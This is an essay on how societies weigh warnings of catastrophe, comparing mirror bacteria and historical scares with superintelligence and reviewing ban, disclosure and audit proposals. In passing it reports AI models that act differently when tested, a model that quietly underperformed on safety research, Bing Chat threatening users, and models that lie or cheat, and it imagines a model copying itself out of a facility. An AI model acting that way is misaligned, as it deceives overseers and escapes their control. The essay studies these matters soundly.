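Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Life on Earth almost exclusively uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make one unless compelling new evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

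Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little resistance, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) adds that most antibiotics would not work, because antibiotics are "handed" too.

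A mirror bacterium might starve, since most of the food it found would have the wrong handedness. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* argues that having no predators might make up for having little food, and that someone could engineer the bacterium to digest ordinary nutrients. In The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, the microbiologist Deepa Agashe points to bacteria that get their energy from light. They can make their own food from simple chemicals, most of which have no handedness.

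The people who gave the warning were unusually credible. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the 38 included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and the group also published a 299-page technical report. Some had worked on creating mirror life and then stopped. They had little to gain professionally from the warning, unlike the AI executives whose motives Grba questions.

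Restraint has also had few drawbacks so far. WHO foresees few benefits from mirror life, because chemists could make useful mirror molecules without it. WHO thinks the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away, and Glickstein (2026) suggests 10 to 30 years in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*.

Two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have refused to support work aimed at creating mirror organisms, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on making mirror cells, ECOticias reports. In July the United States Government (2026) ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives biological agents more harmful properties, and a six-word footnote extended the ban to the creation of mirror organisms. The policy doesn't prohibit privately funded work, and it still allows most research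 done entirely on a computer. As of September, no government had passed a law against making mirror life, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

Scientists still disagree about which earlier steps to forbid. Some would forbid building a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that makes proteins. Others don't want to lose research that could lead to longer-lasting drugs.

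Nobody can test the whole argument safely, but researchers can test parts of it. They already know that mirror molecules can escape the immune system, which is one reason drug developers want them. That supports an essential premise, although a single molecule in the bloodstream is very different from a living infection.

### What the successful warnings had in common

| Danger | Mechanism from known science | Main reviewers | Steps that people could test | Cost of restraint | Restraint |
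|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning atmosphere | Yes | Insiders | Some nuclear reactions | High, in wartime | None |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Scientists on both sides | Survival and infection | Low | Moratorium, then rules |
| Grey goo | Only in outline | Sceptical experts | Almost none | High, if research stopped | None on replicators |
| Black holes | Only under some theories | CERN and outside critics | Effects on stars | High | None |
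| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Scientists from several fields | Effects of mirror molecules | Low so far | Limits on funding |

People restricted research only in the two cases where doing so meant giving up little. That was probably not the only reason the other work went ahead, because strong calculations also showed that the bomb and the collider were safe. We can't tell from these cases what officials would have done if the danger had looked real and stopping had meant giving up a lot, which is the situation that people who want to ban superintelligence think we are in.

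People took a warning seriously when its mechanism was built from known science, but they did not always accept it. The warning about an atmospheric fire had one of the clearest mechanisms of the five. Because the mechanism was so clear, physicists could calculate each gain and loss of energy, which helped them reject the warning.

Hostile review exposed weaknesses in arguments for both danger and safety. It discredited the grey goo scenario, and it led CERN to replace a safety argument that depended on unobserved radiation with one that did not. The atomic scientists faced much less outside scrutiny, and we know mainly from later physicists' checks that their conclusion was right.

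Being able to test the steps in an argument mattered most after a decision had been made. Biologists could relax their rules because they had experiments that measured the danger. No comparable experiment could have shown when it was safe to resume the research Joy wanted people to give up.

Five cases are far too few to establish any of this firmly, and they are well known partly because of how they turned out. People went ahead with only three of the technologies, and none of the three caused the feared disaster. This offers little reassurance, because even if one in five such warnings were true, three in a row would be false about half the time. The list also couldn't include a correct warning about the end of the world that people had ignored, because no one would have survived to record it.

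When a precaution works, the original warning can look like a false alarm. Perhaps recombinant bacteria were never very dangerous, or perhaps the early containment prevented an accident. The experiment with the tumour virus supports the first explanation for that virus, but we can't know what would have happened in the 1970s without the rules.

### How superintelligence compares

The race to build superintelligence resembles the atomic bomb project most in its politics. In both cases, a few experts who feared a rival took a risk on behalf of everyone else. But the physicists had an equation for the danger and could assume the worst about each unknown quantity in it. No such equation exists for an AI takeover, so a company can't show that it has allowed for the worst case.

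CERN could also cite billions of years of natural particle collisions. There is no similar record of machines more intelligent than people, and a company cannot learn from astronomy what usually happens to civilisations that build them.

Sceptics tend to favour comparing superintelligence to grey goo, since both dangers sound like science fiction and involve something that multiplies or improves itself. Drexler could reassure people that nobody had a reason to build a runaway replicator. That reassurance doesn't apply to superintelligence, because AI companies say they are trying to build it and are competing to do it first.

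The rules for recombinant DNA are a more useful model. A regulator could require stronger containment for more capable AI systems and relax the requirement when tests went well. But some AI models already behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, a problem biologists never had with bacteria. Biologists also gave up only a few months of work on certain experiments, while an AI company could lose its lead during a similar pause.

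The argument about mirror bacteria is the closest in structure to the one about superintelligence. Researchers have made some parts of a mirror bacterium but not a whole one, so the practical dispute is about which intermediate steps to forbid. For superintelligence, those steps include improving products that companies already sell. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria believe that nobody is now trying to make them, and chemists can provide most of the benefits in another way. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop projects already under way, and its supporters would have to show that less powerful AI could provide enough of the promised cures.

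## Whether policy can wait for evidence, and what standards have been proposed

The biologists who met at Asilomar had their evidence within a few years, but nobody knows whether evidence about superintelligence will arrive in time to be useful. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work or do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious danger.

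More than 100 experts contributed to this assessment, which makes no policy recommendations. In February 2026, they judged that existing AI systems were not capable enough to escape human control permanently, but were improving in relevant ways, such as working without supervision. They also warned that tests might miss dangerous abilities, because more models now recognise when they are being tested.

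Evidence of this kind goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues, who covered research published before December 2025, wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR's estimate for the best model was more than three hours. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but an official who relied on the older one would have badly underestimated what the newest systems could do.

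### A ban before there is proof

Yudkowsky and Soares think waiting would be fatal. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would cause human extinction. Engineers usually learn from failures such as a bridge collapse, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for superintelligence, because the hardest problems will appear only in machines strong enough to defeat us, and the first failure of such a machine may leave no one to learn from it. They want governments to stop AI companies everywhere from going further, by force if necessary.

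Their colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty to do this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these rules:

- Nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.
- Anyone who uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and must accept monitoring. Smaller training runs are free of restrictions.
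- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. In 2025, that many cost about $500,000.
- Nobody may do research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

People could go on using existing AI, but the limit on training is low. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about four times as much computation to train its R1 model. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. They expect the ban might have to last for decades. They admit it would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, make the United States lose its lead, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also admit it would give authoritarian governments some opportunities, though Scher and colleagues think the present course is worse in that respect. They concede that a ban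 is not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology.

They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and do not try to prove that AI companies will fail to align a superintelligence. Nuclear regulators, for example, take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

This comparison shows that a 10% risk would be far too high to ignore, but it doesn't show that a ban is the right response. Nuclear regulators mostly rely on inspections and safety requirements and let the reactors run. A ban is justified only if nothing milder would work, and many people who put the risk at about 10% don't believe that.

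Someone could combine the two claims by thinking there is a 10% chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are completely right, in which case only a ban would save us, and a 90% chance that there is little to fear. But this person has to defend the probability that superintelligence would be catastrophic *and* that no milder measure would prevent it. That probability can't be higher than the total risk and may be much lower, and a survey that asks only about extinction doesn't measure it.

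One critic of the book, who thinks the risk is high but not extremely high, objected that people won't have to align a superintelligence in one step. They could use AI systems a little below human level to help control slightly better ones, and then repeat the process. This would give researchers both evidence and a lot of help. The critic thought a worldwide ban was very unlikely, and that stopping only the leaders would give their competitors time to catch up.

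A defender of the book replied that gradual progress would help only as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. That reply assumes the disputed point, that lessons from weaker systems won't be enough for stronger ones. But the critic's plan also depends on an unproven assumption, that the AI helpers will do honest work. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse on some safety research, which is a reason to doubt that they will.

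### Evidence that companies have no reason to publish

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also want governments to act early, but in a different way. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring manufacturers to print nutrition facts is process regulation. If scientists know little about an ingredient, that may be a good reason to delay banning it, but it is a reason to introduce labels sooner, because labels help people find out what they are eating.

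Casper and colleagues give several reasons why waiting won't by itself produce evidence about AI. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, since an opponent could use the document in court. A good record can also be misleading, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

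They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print three statements that sound very much alike and invite readers to guess who made them. One is from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

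I think the comparison with the tobacco industry is weaker than it looks. By 1965, researchers had spent 15 years publishing studies that linked smoking to lung cancer, so the industry was asking for more proof than any reasonable person needed. Nobody has comparable data about superintelligence. Honest and dishonest sceptics would also use much the same words, so we can't tell them apart by what they say.

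The better argument is that the companies with the best evidence have little reason to publish it, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives in the debate. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would help governments obtain this evidence. Governments could, for example, require developers to register their most powerful models, let outsiders assess the risks, document how they would shut a system down, and report serious incidents. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States had adopted one, a government institute that studies AI.

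They expect companies to complain that the measures are too much work, and reply that the leading developers had already publicly promised to carry out the most burdensome ones. They also expect companies to complain that the information might lead to stricter laws later. They answer that this would happen only if policymakers concluded from the information that stricter laws were necessary, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

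### Tying policy to evidence

Casper and colleagues also criticise people who do not oppose regulation. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence of risk. Casper and colleagues found their proposals too vague, and complained that five of the 17 had business interests in AI that the article did not disclose.

By the summer of 2025, supporters of evidence-based policy had become much more specific. They were asking governments to encourage testing before models are released, require large AI companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, track harm after release, and protect independent researchers who test models in good faith. They also acknowledged that tobacco and oil companies had used uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing.

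One proposal is to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do without it. If a chatbot explains how to grow a dangerous virus, for instance, officials would ask how much it helps someone who already has a search engine. This is a sensible way to study misuse, but it is not much help with superintelligence, because no existing technology could take control from humanity and so there is no baseline for comparison.

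Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but are nothing like a separate species. One advantage of the policies they prefer is that nobody has to defend a probability of extinction to justify them. For example, securing a hospital's computers protects it from ordinary criminals as well as from a rogue AI.

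But governments can't always follow this rule. Some stockpile smallpox vaccine, although nobody has caught the disease for decades. If the risk of an outbreak were negligible, the vaccine would be a waste of money. The same is true of any precaution that protects against only one danger, and some precautions against superintelligence may be of this kind.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new organisation to study how society can adapt to advanced AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change. In their view, many heads of AI companies wrongly assume that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and some of the industry's fiercest critics focus on slowing AI down because they share this assumption. The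 three researchers favour many kinds of defence and call resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from shocks, the most neglected.

They also plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, to give people early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues think that forecasters are misled by tests where success is easy to check, and that AI is improving much less at open-ended work.

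This is good evidence that AI could not yet do research on its own when they tested it. It doesn't conflict with METR's estimate that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic, since an agent that can't write a worthwhile paper may still save a researcher weeks of programming. The plan to repeat the tests matters more than the first result. If reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, the sceptics will have to take rapid self-improvement more seriously, because the evidence will come from their own tests.

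### Where the two sides agree

Some of these opponents worked together on the international report. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor were in its writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Their practical proposals also overlap a great deal. Both sides want AI companies to disclose more, outsiders to test models, and someone to collect reports of harm. Casper and colleagues also accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, which is most of what Bommasani's group had said about highly committal policies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which aims to summarise what AI researchers around the world agree on, likewise asks policymakers to set up ways for leading developers to report what they know.

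The two sides disagree about a detail, which is how to decide which companies the rules should cover. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on computing power or cost, because a wrong threshold in a registration rule would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork. The other side worries more about relying on such crude measures.

Both sides could also support if-then commitments, in which a government or company decides in advance what it will do if certain evidence appears. For instance, a government might announce that if any model copies itself out of a secure test facility, the developer must stop training stronger models until it can contain them. People who disagree about whether this will ever happen can still agree on the response. Despite the similar name, these commitments avoid the fault Nordmann criticised in if-and-then arguments, where people forget the "if", because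 they take effect only once the condition is met. Yudkowsky and Soares would not be satisfied, because they think it might be too late to respond by the time the decisive evidence appeared.

### Standards for the argument itself

Governments have to decide which arguments to take seriously while researchers are still collecting evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles for AI safety research. Under the code, researchers would release their data and methods, report their failures and conflicts of interest, invite others to try to refute their results, keep a register of what they don't know, and label conjecture clearly. Navaie also wants stronger evidence for a safety claim when the possible failure is more severe and harder to reverse. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure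 in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't set such a target for AI because nobody has the data to calculate one.

As a first check, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment. Nine discussed their own limitations properly, but none cited an independent test of its main claim. Navaie acknowledges that the sample is small and that no one else has checked the judgments, and is working on a larger study with a second reader.

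The code mainly covers claims that something is safe. Claims of danger need standards too, because otherwise campaigners could demand proof from others without having to provide any themselves. The following six standards would suit both kinds of claim, and each has the support of at least one writer discussed so far.

- The author lists the premises, as Carlsmith and Chalmers did, and says which ones are conjecture, as Navaie recommends.
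- The author explains the mechanism by which the harm or benefit would come about. This was Shue's protection against paranoia.
- The author shows how far each doubtful premise can change before the advice changes. Navaie asks researchers to explore different scenarios and to state bluntly the conditions under which a result holds.
- The author predicts something that people can check before the final outcome. Kapoor and colleagues are looking for such signs in their tests of AI research.
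- Someone with no stake in the conclusion tries to refute it. Navaie would require at least one hostile attempt for every major safety claim.
- The author can justify the policy to the people who will pay for it or bear its risks. Narayanan and Kapoor demand this of anyone who restricts AI, and Häggström demands it of anyone who builds a superintelligence.

The draft treaty meets some of these standards better than others. Scher and colleagues openly state their main premise, that companies won't solve the alignment problem in time, and acknowledge a ban's downsides. They do less well on predictions. They cite today's failures, such as models that lie to users or cheat on tasks, as evidence that alignment is hard, but they expect the worst problems to appear only when nobody can recover from them, so it is hard to know how much success with today's models would reassure them. They mention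 a public statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely. This is a condition for lifting the ban, but it doesn't specify what researchers would have to demonstrate.

A company trying to build a superintelligence should have to meet the same standards, because its claim that it will be able to control the machine is as speculative as the claim that it won't.

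Even a well-made argument can fail to persuade people whose values differ from the author's. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) try to avoid this problem by advising people how to adjust the priorities they already have. They explicitly assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence may arrive this century. For someone who currently gives a political goal weight X, they look for a rule f(X) that describes how much weight that person should give it if superintelligence is coming. A socialist and a libertarian may disagree about how much countries should cooperate, for example, but if a failure to cooperate could destroy humanity, both have reason to want more cooperation than they do now. Bostrom and colleagues accept only advice that everyone could welcome if everyone followed it, which rules out advice to attack rivals first.

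This approach is useful because officials who follow it don't have to settle how much future generations count. But it doesn't specify how far they should go in the direction it recommends. "More safety research" might mean one extra grant or half the science budget. The directions can also conflict, since Bostrom and colleagues want superintelligence to arrive soon enough to benefit people now alive and also want its developers to take great care. Directional advice isn't always mild, either. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that one way to prevent a fatal failure of cooperation might be to favour a path that gives somebody a decisive advantage over everyone else, and most people would want a very strong argument before agreeing to that.

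### A scale of measures

How far a government should go depends partly on how much would be lost if the argument for acting turned out to be wrong. A version of Navaie's rule for safety claims applies to policy: a measure needs a stronger argument when it risks greater losses and is harder to undo.

| Measure | Cost if the danger isn't real | How easily a government can undo it | What the argument has to show |
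|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Money and researchers' time | Easily | Nobody has ruled out the danger, and research could tell us more about it |
| Disclosure | Paperwork and some loss of secrecy | Easily, except for what companies have already published | Companies know things that outsiders need to know |
| Incident reporting | Paperwork and bad publicity | Easily | Small failures could warn us of larger ones |
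| Independent audits | Fees, delays and access to trade secrets | Fairly easily | There is a plausible mechanism, and auditors could find signs of it |
| Conditional pauses | Months of lost progress if the condition is met | Easily, if the rules say how the pause ends | The condition is a reliable sign of serious danger |
| Bans | Lost cures, lost growth and intrusive enforcement | With difficulty | Catastrophe is a realistic possibility, milder measures would fail, and the ban would work |

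The order is only approximate, since a huge research programme could cost more than a short pause, and a badly designed audit could do more harm than either. But the scale helps explain why people who disagree completely about extinction can support the same law. Disclosure and incident reporting hardly need a speculative argument, because fraud, hacking and dangerous medical advice are reason enough for them.

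American states have so far passed laws from the middle of the scale and below. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish their safety frameworks, report safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

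The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is similar to the other two laws but goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to do so. Given Navaie's finding about independent tests, the audit may be the most valuable requirement in any of the three laws, provided that the auditors are competent and free to report what they find.

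All three laws mainly regulate process, so a legislator could vote for them without believing that anyone will build a superintelligence. They are also fairly lenient. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. A company might decide to risk the fine to hide something embarrassing, though it would also have to consider the publicity.

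### What if the cheap measures are useless?

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares can object that this scale starts from the wrong end. If they are right, a company could publish its safety framework, report every incident within 72 hours, pass its audit, and then build the machine that kills everyone. The defender of their book made this objection to the "easier wins" the critic wanted, arguing that measures don't count as wins if they leave us nearly as likely to die as before.

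The force of this objection depends on whether there will be a warning. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if governments do nothing, w the probability that disclosure, reports and audits reveal the danger in time, and a the probability that governments then manage to stop it. The remaining risk is

r × (1 − w × a).

Suppose that r is 10%, w is 40% and a is 50%. The measures then lower the risk from 10% to 8%, which would be a large reduction for measures that require only some paperwork. But someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares might put r at 95% and w at only 5%. With the same chance of a successful response, the risk falls only from 95% to about 93%.

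The objection is therefore correct if there will be almost no warning, because measures meant mainly to produce a warning can't help much in that case. The evidence on whether there will be warning is mixed. Researchers have already caught AI models misbehaving, which suggests that some warnings will come early, but automated monitors can miss them. A warning also has to convince people, and a government that received an alarming audit might spend a year arguing about what it meant.

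Resilience has a similar limit. Better vaccines and more secure power grids would block some of the ways an AI could do enormous damage, and would help with disasters caused by weaker systems or by people. They are less likely to stop a superintelligence, which could look for a weakness nobody had thought to fix.

The scale leaves out preparation. Governments can raise a, the chance in the formula that they respond successfully, by preparing to stop AI development before they decide whether to stop it. They could keep a register of advanced chips, work out how to check what the chips are being used for, and give a regulator the legal power to halt a training run. If this raised a from 50% to 80%, the remaining risk in the first example would fall from 8% to 6.8%.

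In the second example, it would still be above 90%. But preparation has another advantage for people who expect no warning. If they persuade governments by argument alone, governments will be able to enforce a ban only if they know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues propose introducing their treaty in stages for reasons like this, and they warn that a ban will become harder to enforce as chips spread and developers learn to do more with less computation. Monitoring computing power is unusual in that the critic who opposed an immediate ban also favours it, and thinks it would be extremely valuable to be able to slow AI down later.

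Preparation falls between audits and conditional pauses. It is much less burdensome than a pause, but a government that can see what every large computer is doing could misuse that power, and agencies tend to outlive the reason for creating them. Its supporters therefore need to offer a plausible mechanism for the danger and show that governments couldn't build these abilities quickly enough after a warning. They have a good case on the second point, because negotiating inspections between the United States and China would take years, while the best AI systems have changed a great deal within months.

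People who want an immediate ban have to show more than a high probability of catastrophe, because a government that expected a clear warning and had prepared for it could reasonably wait. They also have to argue that no usable warning will come, or that governments would fail to act on it.
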